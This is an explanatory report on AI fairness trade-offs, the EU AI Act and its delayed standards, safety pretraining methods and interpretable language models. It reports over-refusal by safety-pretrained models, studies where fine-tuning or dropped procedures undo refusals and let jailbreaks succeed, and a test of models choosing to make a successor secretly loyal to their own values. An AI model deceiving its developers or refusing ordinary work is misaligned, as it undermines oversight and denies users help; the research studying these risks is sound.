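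When precision and detection are the same for both groups, their false-positive rates can differ only because their base rates do. With these base rates, one group's false-positive rate is four times the other's, however good the assistant is. If engineers raised both precision and detection to 95 percent, the false-positive rates would fall to 5 percent and 1.25 percent. That would be well worth doing because it would shrink the gap from 15 percentage points to less than 4. But the gap closes completely only if the base rates are equal or the assistant never raises a false alarm.

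The developer can equalise the false-alarm rates by giving up either detection or precision. To bring the older patients' rate down to 5 percent while keeping precision at 80 percent, the assistant could catch only 20 percent of the urgent older patients, missing 400 out of 500. Or the developer could keep detection at 80 percent and let the false-alarm rate among younger patients rise to 20 percent. Then only half of the younger patients rated urgent would actually be urgent, and nurses would probably learn to take the rating less seriously for younger patients. A hospital would surely reject the first option, but that choice depends on how serious it considers missed emergencies, which the formula can't determine.

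The best-known dispute of this kind concerns COMPAS, software that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. As Kaas and colleagues recount, the news organisation ProPublica called it discriminatory because black defendants were more likely to be wrongly labelled high risk, and white defendants were more likely to be wrongly labelled low risk. Its defenders answered that a given score meant about the same likelihood of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both sides could be right about the numbers, because recorded reoffending was more common among the black defendants in the data. They disagreed about which kind of equality the courts owed people.

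A developer who advertises a system as "fair by design" therefore has to say which kind of fairness the design provides. Kaas and colleagues use the phrase in a more modest sense, asking developers to write an assurance case that covers the system's whole life and explains why they chose particular fairness goals. Their example is a system that predicts which patients with type 2 diabetes will develop high blood pressure. An assurance case lets outsiders dispute the choice of goals, though it cannot remove the conflict between metrics. The company behind COMPAS has not publicly explained why it prefers one measure.

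Base rates can also change. If older patients are more often urgent cases partly because they struggle to get an appointment with a family doctor, making more appointments available would narrow the gap in a way that retraining the assistant could not.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act follows the same steps to turn principles into requirements for a whole market. Its main design requirements apply to two groups of "high-risk" systems. The first is AI for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, credit scoring, marking exams and emergency patient triage. The second is AI that is a safety component of a product covered by existing safety law, such as a lift or a medical device, or is itself such a product.

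Makers of these systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, use data of suitable quality, write technical documentation, keep logs, give users the information they need, make human oversight possible, and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must reduce risks through design, as far as is technically feasible, before they turn to controls and user training, which is the same order that machinery designers follow. They must also test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined in advance. The Act provides no metrics or thresholds for, say, a triage assistant.

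The omnibus added a prohibition that shows how much an open-ended requirement leaves to judgement. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may put an AI system on the EU market without "reasonable and adequate" safeguards if its design or training makes sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, a foreseeable and reproducible result. The recitals, the explanatory part of the law, mention cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. Some of these safeguards are built in and others are added on. The law allows either kind, but they must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Nobody has set a threshold for how often a determined user may succeed in producing it before the safeguards stop being adequate.

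For high-risk systems, the EU relies on harmonised standards, which are technical documents that recognised European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. If the Commission judges that a standard satisfies the law, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A maker who follows the standard then has a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities presume the system meets the requirements the standard covers. The Commission traces this approach to 1985, when the EU began to put only "essential requirements" into product laws and leave the technical details to standards. The approach has worked well enough for most products, but it is much harder to specify the details of a requirement that an AI system be appropriately accurate than of one that a lift stop level with the floor.

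### Standards that came late

In May 2023 the Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for the AI standards. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). In October 2025 they adopted a measure they described as exceptional and temporary. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft can skip the formal vote if it gets a positive result in the enquiry, the stage at which national members and other interested parties comment. The committee then deals with the comments in the next version.

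The first harmonised standard, EN 18286, took effect on 14 October 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). It covers quality management, meaning a company's procedures for developing and checking its systems. A company could follow all of these procedures without ever setting a limit on how many emergencies its triage assistant may miss.

The standards that deal more directly with the system itself are still drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for enquiry in May, as did standards on cybersecurity and logging. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists the cybersecurity standard for publication in January 2027, and its *prEN 18229-1* lists the logging standard for the end of May 2027. If the Commission again needs about three months, the logging standard would take effect around the end of August 2027. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, such as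 the language model inside the triage assistant, by October 2026. It instead points developers to a code of practice, which does not give them a presumption of conformity.

The omnibus regulation, signed on 8 July and in force from 27 July, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. The start date for the listed uses moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products moved to 2 August 2028. The recitals give the late standards as a main reason, along with delays in setting up national authorities.

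A maker that lawfully sold at least one unit of a given type and model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. Such exemptions are normal, but this one may lead makers to put off redesigns that would make their systems safer.

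Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels only gave itself more time. Consumer groups would not share Raposo's view that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but "cosmetic" is largely accurate for the listed uses. Their makers must meet mostly the same requirements as before, sixteen months later than planned. The omnibus changed more for products. It moved machinery out of the Act's main regime, so equivalent AI requirements will apply through machinery law. It also narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI that serves only convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

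### Which systems their makers may assess

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, someone must assess whether it meets the requirements. For most of the listed uses, the maker does this assessment.

| High-risk system | Requirements apply from | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics, such as hiring or credit scoring | 2 December 2027 | The maker |
| Biometric systems, such as face or emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 | The maker, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications; otherwise an outside body |
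| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices or toys | 2 August 2028 | Whoever the product's own safety law requires |

Some product laws let a manufacturer do without an outside assessor if it has followed harmonised standards. For a product containing high-risk AI, the European Union now allows this only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards, or specifications written by the Commission, that cover all of the AI requirements. Only one standard for those requirements is available, and it covers quality management, so no manufacturer can currently use this exemption for such a product.

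The triage assistant is on the list of uses, but it is probably also a medical device, since it influences treatment. Under the omnibus, such a system follows the procedure in the product law, and EU medical-device law generally requires an outside body to assess software of this kind. A company selling software that ranks job applicants has no such second law to satisfy, so it can choose its own fairness metric and threshold, run the test, and declare that the system complies. Authorities can still investigate and fine the company afterwards, but nobody outside it has to review the choice of metric before the software is used.

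### Whether standards bodies should settle questions of value

Critics object that this arrangement hands political decisions to engineers. Galvagna (2023), in *Inclusive AI governance*, argues that EU policymakers seem to rely on technical standards for detailed guidance on protecting fundamental rights, although standards bodies appear to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret those rights. In the fairness calculation, for example, a standards committee that required equal precision and equal detection would be deciding that older patients should bear more of the false alarms, even if its members didn't see it that way.

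Who sits on the committee therefore matters. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks lobbying, analysed the 143 members of CEN and CENELEC's joint AI committee (Euronews, 2025). It found that 55 percent came from companies and consultancies and 9 percent, or about 13 people, from civil society. Microsoft and IBM each had four members. Companies know most about how the systems work, and a committee without them would probably write standards that nobody could follow. But companies also have to pay for whatever the standards require.

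The campaign group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committees' minutes, and to make consultants name their clients. It relied partly on a 2016 judgment in which the EU's highest court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. People can normally find out who wrote the law, but when the group asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations, officials said they held no documents showing them.

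The European Commission (2025) had already conceded that putting fundamental rights into a product-safety law "might appear as a new challenge". In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission described the controls on the standards. Seven of its officials follow the committee's work as observers, without drafting or voting. The Commission reviews every finished standard before giving it legal effect. After that, member states and the European Parliament can object formally, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the reference to the standard. In its decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, the European Ombudsman (2026) found no maladministration. It considered the Commission's review meaningful but suggested ways to make the standards bodies more transparent.

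Defenders of the system also reply that somebody has to set the thresholds. Parliament cannot vote on an acceptable error rate for every kind of software, and without standards each maker would choose its own in private. The defenders argue that a committee of 143 people, even an unbalanced one, is better than that, and that it can correct a mistaken threshold far more quickly than legislators can amend a law.

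The reply is convincing that somebody must decide, but less convincing about the safeguards. The Commission checks a standard against the Act, but the Act requires "appropriate" accuracy, which gives the Commission little to check a number against. The Commission also describes standard-setting as a private activity and says it may not interfere with the technical content once a standard meets the legal requirements. Revision is a weaker protection under the accelerated procedure, because a patients' group that objects to a threshold during the enquiry may have to wait for the next edition while makers already rely on the current one.

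A committee could also avoid the question by writing a standard that tells makers to choose a suitable metric, justify it and document the result. That would be easier to agree on than a number. Critics could no longer say that engineers had settled a question of value, but the company selling the product would be left to settle it instead.

It would make more sense for a public authority to decide which errors to compare and how large a gap to tolerate, as the American employment agencies did with their four-fifths rule, and for the standards committees to decide how to measure them. An engineer's training is not much help in deciding, for example, how many healthy 80-year-olds should spend a night on a monitor. The AI Act already allows this division, because the Commission may write common specifications when standards are missing or don't sufficiently address fundamental rights. The process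 would probably be slow, and officials might choose badly.

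## Building safety into a model during training

Developers usually teach a language model to refuse prohibited requests during post-training. Several research groups have instead tried changing the pretraining data by removing dangerous text, rewriting it, labelling it, or adding examples of good behaviour. Removal works fairly well for keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model, but the results are more mixed for dispositions, meaning how a model tends to behave.

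### Why refusals are an added-on safeguard

Refusals count as an added-on safeguard because they leave the pretrained model's abilities mostly in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Jain and colleagues (2023), who say that fine-tuning typically adds a "wrapper" around a model's capabilities and rarely alters them.

When a model is taught to refuse harmful requests only after pretraining, further training can weaken those refusals, even if it has nothing to do with safety. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, pretrained a model in the ordinary way, taught it to refuse harmful requests, and then trained it a little more on school maths problems. After the maths training, the share of harmful requests the model complied with nearly quadrupled. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, collect possible explanations from earlier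 studies, such as that safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer and relies on a small fraction of the network. A hospital that trained its triage assistant further on its own records might therefore weaken the assistant's refusals without meaning to.

Some researchers try to delete knowledge after pretraining, which they call unlearning. One common method retrains the model to turn its internal representation of a forbidden topic into noise while leaving its representations of other topics unchanged. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), such methods have tended to obscure hazardous knowledge rather than remove it, and training on a handful of unrelated examples can be enough to undo them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) suggests this is because networks are not organised in a way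 that lets engineers remove one capability without affecting others.

Judged by what someone would have to remake to remove it, most unlearning is therefore as much an added-on safeguard as refusals are.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A model cannot reveal what it never learned, so a developer can try to leave dangerous material out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues, mostly at the research group EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, tested how well this works. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, and tried to keep out biology that could help someone make a weapon. As a fairly harmless stand-in for the dangerous material, they used the topics covered by a public set of expert-written multiple-choice questions.

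The filter has two stages. First, a program searches each document for words on a list that a larger language model compiled from about 24,000 biology documents. More than 90 percent of the training documents contain too few of these words to be flagged, so they skip the second stage. A small classifier then reads the rest and rejects the ones that look dangerous. Because it reads so few documents, the classifier used only 0.83 percent as much computation as training the model. The team also tried a cruder version that removed everything the word list flagged, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. They trained another model with the word list alone until the last 50 billion tokens, then added the classifier, which let more harmless science through.

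Always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on the original test questions, so the team removed those that other models could guess from the options alone. On the remaining questions, the model trained on unfiltered data scored about 44 percent and the one trained on more lightly filtered data scored 34 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering hardly reduced their general knowledge.

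The team then trained the filtered models on the kind of text it had filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best post-training safeguards. Even harmless training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid the post-training safeguards, but it didn't restore the knowledge that filtering had kept out of the filtered models.

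This is impressive compared with the alternatives, but less so in absolute terms. Three hundred million tokens is not a large amount, as O'Brien and colleagues concede. It is about 1/1,800 of the original training, and the whole run took roughly 17 hours on two high-end chips. They expect suitable text to be harder to obtain than computing power, since the research dataset and its test questions reportedly cost more than $200,000 to produce. They leave open how much of an obstacle that would be.

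A filtered model can also use information that someone gives it. The team prepared 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts and asked them with and without the abstract that contained the answer. With the abstract, the filtered models performed well, much like the unfiltered one. This gap is serious because assistants now routinely search the web. A post-training method that disrupts how the model processes the topic helped to close it, and combining filtering with this method was more robust across the tests than using either alone. Every combination failed when the team both retrained the model and supplied the text.

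The gap can even be useful to a developer that keeps its weights private. The developer could connect a filtered model to a biology database for vetted laboratories only, which moves the safeguard from the model to the system around it.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Language models can learn from small fragments of text. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from stray phrases quoted in its English training documents. A filter that keeps or removes whole documents must either let such fragments through or throw out a lot of good text with them.

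Rathi and Radford therefore label individual tokens. In one version, the training program ignores the model's errors on the flagged tokens. In the other, it also replaces those tokens with a blank placeholder. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. Models of this size are too weak to do anything dangerous, so the researchers chose medicine as the subject to remove and tried to preserve the models' knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject.

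The placeholder version worked best. A model with 1.8 billion weights trained this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents had a smaller effect, matching an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions and did slightly worse on biology. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models.

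Rathi and Radford found that token filtering makes it easier to train a model to refuse questions about the filtered subject, even though the model knows little about it. After the same short course of refusal training, the token-filtered placeholder model declined medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and did not become noticeably more reluctant to answer ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Their explanation is that the token-filtered model only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. But it struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease, so a developer probably could not teach it to refuse questions about one filtered subject and discuss another.

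The evidence on retraining is less encouraging. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing document filtering took only about 1.5 times as much text as undoing unlearning, though the placeholder version took 13 times as much. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reports even smaller amounts. A document-filtered model with about a billion weights needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers to match an unfiltered one, and a token-filtered model needed 230,000.

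These figures are far smaller than the 300 million tokens in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, probably in large part because the studies use different tests to decide when tampering has succeeded. *Deep Ignorance* counts correct answers to hard factual questions. The other two studies measure how well the model predicts medical papers on average, and a model may improve at that by learning the papers' style and vocabulary before it learns much medicine. A claim that a model resists tampering therefore means little unless the developer also names the test.

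Glarou and Jaggi's own method supplements filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they take one step that makes the model worse at predicting medical documents that the filter removed. In a model with about a billion weights, this raised the retraining needed to recover the filtered knowledge to 2.1 million tokens, 20 times as much as with filtering alone, with little loss of general ability. The advantage was only threefold in their smallest model, so it seems to grow with scale. Even so, 2.1 million tokens is only about one ten-thousandth of the amount used in pretraining. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) also shows that models with identical outputs can relearn filtered material to different degrees, so testing a model's answers is not enough to establish that it will resist relearning.

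### Rewriting and labelling harmful text

Maini and colleagues wanted a model that would decline all kinds of harmful requests, from harassment to fraud, but filtering alone worked against this goal. Their model had 1.7 billion weights. Classifiers first rated its web text for harm on a scale from 0 to 5, and the team handled the text differently depending on the rating.

A language model put the text rated 1 to 3 in context by rewriting it. For example, a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. The worst text, rated 4 or 5, became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why. The team then turned these dialogues into short educational articles about ethics. The team also scattered a warning tag through harmful passages to teach the model being trained to associate the tag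 with harm. When the finished model generates text, a modified procedure looks one token ahead and drops the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the tag.

To see what each ingredient contributed, the team gave the model ordinary refusal training, then some training on maths problems, and measured how many harmful requests it complied with.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests the model complied with |
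|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only text rated 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten text added | 33.6% |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| Ethics articles added | 20.0% |
| Warning tags added | about 8% (8.4% in the paper's summary) |

Training only on safe text made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues think this is because the model had never seen unsafe patterns and so did not learn how to respond to them. The ethics articles and refusal dialogues together helped more than the rewriting did, which suggests that showing a model examples of good behaviour matters at least as much as removing bad material.

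The last step is less built in than the others. Li and colleagues point out that the tags are much less effective without the modified writing procedure, which anyone running the weights on their own computer can leave out. At least part of the drop from 20 to 8 percent may therefore depend on something closer to an output filter than to a property of the model.

It is also unclear how much the method causes over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests. Maini and colleagues mention a modest effect in their introduction, but their test on 300 harmless requests that sound suspicious found none. Li and colleagues later gave the released model 300 ordinary requests. It answered 89 percent of them helpfully, compared with 94 percent for their own conventionally trained model. On a test of following precise instructions, it scored 13 percent and their model scored 27 percent. They attribute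 this to severe over-refusal, but the two models also had different post-training data, so the safety measures may not account for the whole gap.

O'Brien and colleagues ran their own tests on two models from the project, one trained on ordinary text and one on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. The filtered model was only slightly harder to retrain into harmful behaviour, and it was considerably easier to steer into it with examples in the prompt. This is almost the reverse of what they had found for biology.

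They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small number of documents, such as a laboratory technique. Being abusive or going along with a harmful request requires no rare facts, so removing a small set of documents would not prevent either. The results so far fit this hypothesis, but it still needs a direct test because the two sets of experiments differ in model size, data and tests as well as in what the filter removed.

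### Adding text about well-behaved AI

Adding good examples to the training data might give a model good dispositions even if removing bad ones does not. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that pretraining text often describes AI systems that deceive people and seize power, in both science fiction and safety research. A model told it is an AI assistant might predict that it should behave the same way.

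The researchers compared four models with 6.9 billion weights, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary text, and the second on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1 percent synthetic documents, such as stories, news articles and research papers. These documents described AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations in the third model's data, and behaving well in the fourth's. The researchers then tested the models on thousands of two-option dilemmas. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it either faithful to its developers' specification or secretly loyal to the model's own values.

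The model trained on ordinary text chose the bad option 45 percent of the time. Removing text about AI brought this down to 31 percent, and adding good examples brought it down to 9 percent. Adding bad examples raised it to 51 percent. The difference remained after the models received identical post-training. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples still chose the bad option 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text.

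The model learned something more general than the answers to particular dilemmas. The team had written the synthetic documents to match the situations in the questions, so the model could have learned only those answers. To check, the team held back 1,503 questions based on textbooks and wrote no documents for them. Bad choices on these questions fell from 40 to 6 percent.

It is unclear whether the model learned to behave well. Picking the better of two options is very different from acting well during hours of work with real tools, and the models were too weak to be tested on that. Tice and colleagues could also afford only one training run for each condition. Adding the good examples lowered scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. After post-training, the model trained on extra stories about bad AIs behaved better than the ordinary one, which shows how poorly researchers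 understand the interaction between these training stages.

The team got most of the benefit by adding good examples only in the last 1 percent of training before post-training. After post-training, that model chose badly 15 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent when the examples ran throughout. A developer can therefore apply the method to a model it already has. But the result also suggests that the disposition is not built in very deeply. If half a billion tokens at the end can instil good behaviour, a similar amount of different text can probably replace it, and late bad examples did make the models worse. The improvement survived harmless further training, but that is an easier test than a deliberate attempt to reverse it.

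### Training a model to check its own output

Li and colleagues doubt that safe data could ever be enough, because a model can draw harmful conclusions from harmless facts. To show this, they created a small artificial world of drugs and their effects. In it, a model may state what a drug does, even if the effect is dangerous, because patients need to know about side effects. But answering the reverse question, such as which drug would give somebody heart failure, counts as harmful.

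Researchers removed every document that answered a harmful question and trained a model with 135 million weights on the rest. After refusal training and further harmless training, the model still answered 43 percent of the harmful questions correctly, apparently by reasoning backwards from the permitted facts. Removing every mention of a dangerous effect reduced that score to nearly zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73 to 54 percent. This is a toy experiment, but the problem probably gets worse as models get better at reasoning, because a stronger model can work out more of what a filter removed.

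Safety Reflection Pretraining teaches a model to monitor itself. A small classifier labels each passage of up to about 100 words in the pretraining text as either "safe" or "unsafe" with a category such as violence, and the label is inserted after the passage. The model learns to produce these labels as it writes and to stop after an unsafe one. The main model had 1.7 billion weights and was trained on 100 billion tokens, and versions from 135 million to 4 billion weights showed similar benefits.

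In one set of attempts to bypass refusals, a conventionally trained model complied with 64 percent of harmful requests. Models that learned the verdicts only in pretraining did no better, at 65 percent. Compliance fell to 18 percent when models learned them only in post-training, and to 7 percent when they learned them in both stages. Most of the improvement came from post-training, while pretraining made refusal more reliable. General ability stayed about the same.

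These tests assume that the developer keeps control of the model. Customers may submit their own training data, but the developer mixes in about 30 of its own examples and prompts the model to begin with a verdict. With both measures in place, the model complied with only 7 percent of harmful requests even after training on harmful examples. When Li and colleagues dropped both, as anyone with the weights could, compliance rose to 79.5 percent. After training on harmless examples, dropping them raised compliance from zero to about 21 percent. The habit of self-checking seems almost as fragile as an ordinary refusal when someone else has the weights.

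### Evidence from frontier models

None of these experiments used a model close to the frontier. Leading developers do filter their pretraining data, but when O'Brien and colleagues reviewed six public documents from these companies, they found no precise account of what the companies had removed, how much, or how they had checked that the filtering worked. Some recent reports give a little more detail. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work. This filtering protects privacy and decency but is not meant to keep information about weapons out of the training data.

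The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says filtering is effective against some unwanted capabilities, but lists high costs, filtering errors and damage to data quality as obstacles to using it at full scale. Running the filter may not be the main cost, as it was cheap in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments. Testing whether a filter works requires pretraining a model with it and, ideally, another without it. Each of Tice and colleagues' runs took the equivalent of about 20,000 hours on one high-end chip, for models far smaller than commercial ones.

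Developers of some specialised biology models have excluded data on viruses from training as a safeguard. The makers of Evo 2, which models DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, and the makers of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins. But according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), nobody had established how well this kind of safeguard withstands retraining in biology models, or how that changes with model size.

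It would be risky to assume that filtering results from small models carry over to frontier models. Rathi and Radford found that filtering weakens larger models more on the forbidden subject, but that larger models need less retraining, as a share of their pretraining, to recover it. Frontier models are also much better at using search tools and reasoning from basic principles, which could help them make up for missing knowledge.

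The question is most urgent for models whose weights anyone can download. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says these models are only several months behind the best private ones, and warns that some could enable serious misuse even with safeguards. One possible answer is to train a model so that its dangerous knowledge ends up in a separate module, then release the model without that module. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, researchers have so far shown this only at small scale.

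A separate module would also make filtering mistakes easier to correct. Suppose a developer learns after months of pretraining that its filter removed information about anthrax that emergency departments need. Without a separate module, the developer could either repeat the pretraining at great expense or try to teach the finished model the missing material, which a good filter is supposed to make difficult.

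## Building transparency into a model

Filtering the training data does not show a developer why the finished model gives a particular answer. One way to find out is to train an opaque model as usual and explain its answers afterwards, which researchers call post-hoc interpretability. The alternative, called inherent or intrinsic interpretability, is to build a model whose workings people can read. Post-hoc interpretability is far more common, largely because it works on models that already exist.

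### The case for readable models

A typical explanation tool doesn't look inside the model. It would change one patient's details slightly, record how the triage assistant's suggestion changes, and fit a simple formula to the results. The nurse might then read that low oxygen accounted for most of the rating. But the formula only approximates what the assistant does for cases close to that one. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard for models that are readable by design. The model must use the readable parts to compute its output, so that changing one of them changes the output.

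Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for readable models in a 2019 article, which urged people to use them for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. Rudin argued that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong the other 10 percent, and the user can't tell when. Rudin also called it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. When the data is a table of meaningful variables, simple models often do about as well as complex ones. For example, three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as the COMPAS software that courts use.

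The cost is not always zero. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, a 2026 paper, compares a black box with a generalised additive model, which learns one curve for each input and adds up the values:

score = constant + f₁(oxygen) + f₂(age) + f₃(heart rate) + …

The black box ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 91.7 percent of the time, and the additive model did so 90.0 percent of the time. Some hospitals would gladly accept that small loss of accuracy for a model they can read. Rich Caruana and colleagues showed why in 2015, with a readable model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma. Those patients had done well only because hospitals treated them more intensively. A hospital that trusted the model might have sent them home, and checking its accuracy on past records would not have revealed the problem.

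Rudin's argument is weaker for text and images. A doctor can make sense of a curve for age, but not of a curve for the 4,000th pixel of a photograph. To make a model that uses such data readable, somebody first has to turn the pixels or words into concepts that people have names for.

### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck is a layer that routes a model's prediction through concepts people can name. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the modern version in 2020. One part of the model maps the input to concepts, and another maps the concepts to the answer. In triage, the first part might estimate from the nurse's note whether the patient is short of breath, confused or in severe pain. The second part would receive only those estimates, and would usually multiply each by a weight and add the results.

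If the model misses the confusion, the nurse can switch that concept on, and the rating changes accordingly. With most opaque models, the nurse can only reject the whole answer.

However, the model can use only what is on the list. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) describes this as a limit on accuracy and explains that many designers get around it by adding a side channel, an extra route from the input to the answer. If pregnancy is not on the list, the side channel could still carry that information, but the nurse would not see it.

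A language model's next-token probabilities come from a score for each candidate word. With an additive bottleneck, that score is a plain sum:

score of a word = contribution of concept 1 + contribution of concept 2 + … + residual

Each concept's contribution to a word's score is its activity multiplied by its weight for that word. The residual is the part of the score that the concepts don't explain. Suppose the model is about to write "ambulance". The concept "medical emergency" has an activity of 0.8 and a weight of 2.5 for this word, so it contributes 2.0. Another concept, "road transport", contributes 0.5, and the residual contributes 1.5. These add up to a score of 4.0, of which the named concepts account for 2.5, or 62.5 percent.

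Contributions can also be negative. With a residual of −1.5, the score would be only 1.0, and the same division would give a meaningless 250 percent. Researchers therefore use absolute values, which again gives 2.5 / (2.5 + 1.5), or 62.5 percent.

### Steerling-8B

The largest test of this idea so far is Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company built it. The researchers work for Guide Labs, which offers the model to users through its own product, so they have a commercial interest in the results.

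The team needed a list of concepts broad enough to cover a model's entire training text, but none existed. They had a language model tag 44 million short passages, which produced about 14 million different tags. They then grouped similar tags, discarded incoherent groups, had a language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. This left 33,732 named concepts, such as "academic and commercial publishing". A smaller model marked which of these concepts appeared in each of about 11 billion passages.

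Steerling's concept module sits just before the last step, where the model scores words. It splits the model's internal state into named concepts, unnamed concepts and a residual. The model learns the unnamed concepts during training, and there are three times as many of them as named ones. Training penalises the model for missing a named concept, and it trains the unnamed concepts to capture what the named ones don't, without duplicating them. The final version uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts at a time, to keep the number manageable for a person to inspect.

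The module accounts for 4 percent of the weights, and the team calculates that it would be under 1 percent of a frontier model. To measure how much it reduces ability, they trained small models with and without it over three orders of magnitude of compute. They tested both ordinary next-token models and diffusion models like Steerling, which fill in blanks within a block of text. They describe the reduction as a small offset that stayed fixed as scale increased. Extrapolating from the small models gave an expected loss of 2.61 for Steerling, and the actual loss was slightly worse at 2.72.

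The trend probably makes the design look somewhat better than it is. The list of concepts was the same size for every model, so at 10 million weights the concept module made up about 89 percent of the model. The team acknowledges that this held back the smallest readable models and makes the improvement with size look steeper.

Before instruction training, Steerling averaged 51.6 percent on seven benchmarks, compared with about 58 percent for six open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The gap widened after instruction training, when Steerling averaged 33.6 percent on six benchmarks, ahead of Llama 2 at 27.9 but far behind the three strongest peers, at 51.7 to 55.4. Steerling's smaller compute may explain much of the difference. An otherwise identical model trained on the same data without the concept module would show how much, whereas the peers also differ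 in data and design. The peers date from 2023 to early 2025, so matching them would still leave Steerling far behind today's best systems.

### What passes outside the named concepts

Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 87.6 percent of Steerling's scores before instruction training and 89.3 percent after it, but these figures include unnamed concepts. Suppose that 1.0 of the residual's 1.5 in the "ambulance" example came from unnamed concepts instead. The reported share would rise from 62.5 to 87.5 percent, even though the named concepts contributed no more than before. Someone can study and name an unnamed concept afterwards, but that is close to the after-the-fact explanation that the design was supposed to replace.

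The team considered removing the residual, which would have raised the reported share to 100 percent, but kept it because the model lost too much ability without it. They randomly blanked out part of the residual during training to discourage the model from relying on it.

The residual also makes the module easy to detach. It is the original internal state minus the concepts, so adding the concepts back always gives the original state. Based on the published equations, anyone with the weights could delete the module and get the same answers. The effect of the training would be much harder to remove, because it pushed the model to organise its internal state around the named concepts.

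Information can also leak through a named concept. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form of leakage as I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y), meaning that the model's version of a concept (Ĉ) reveals more about the answer (Y) than the true concept (C) does. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that classifies people as male or female and encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". The concept label and the answer can both be correct, so ordinary testing may not reveal the problem.

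Researchers can test for leakage by scrambling the concepts so that they no longer match the images. A model that relies on what the concepts mean should then do no better than chance, which is 10 percent with ten classes. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports strong leakage in an earlier design but no sign of it in its own, so leakage can be avoided, at least in image classifiers.

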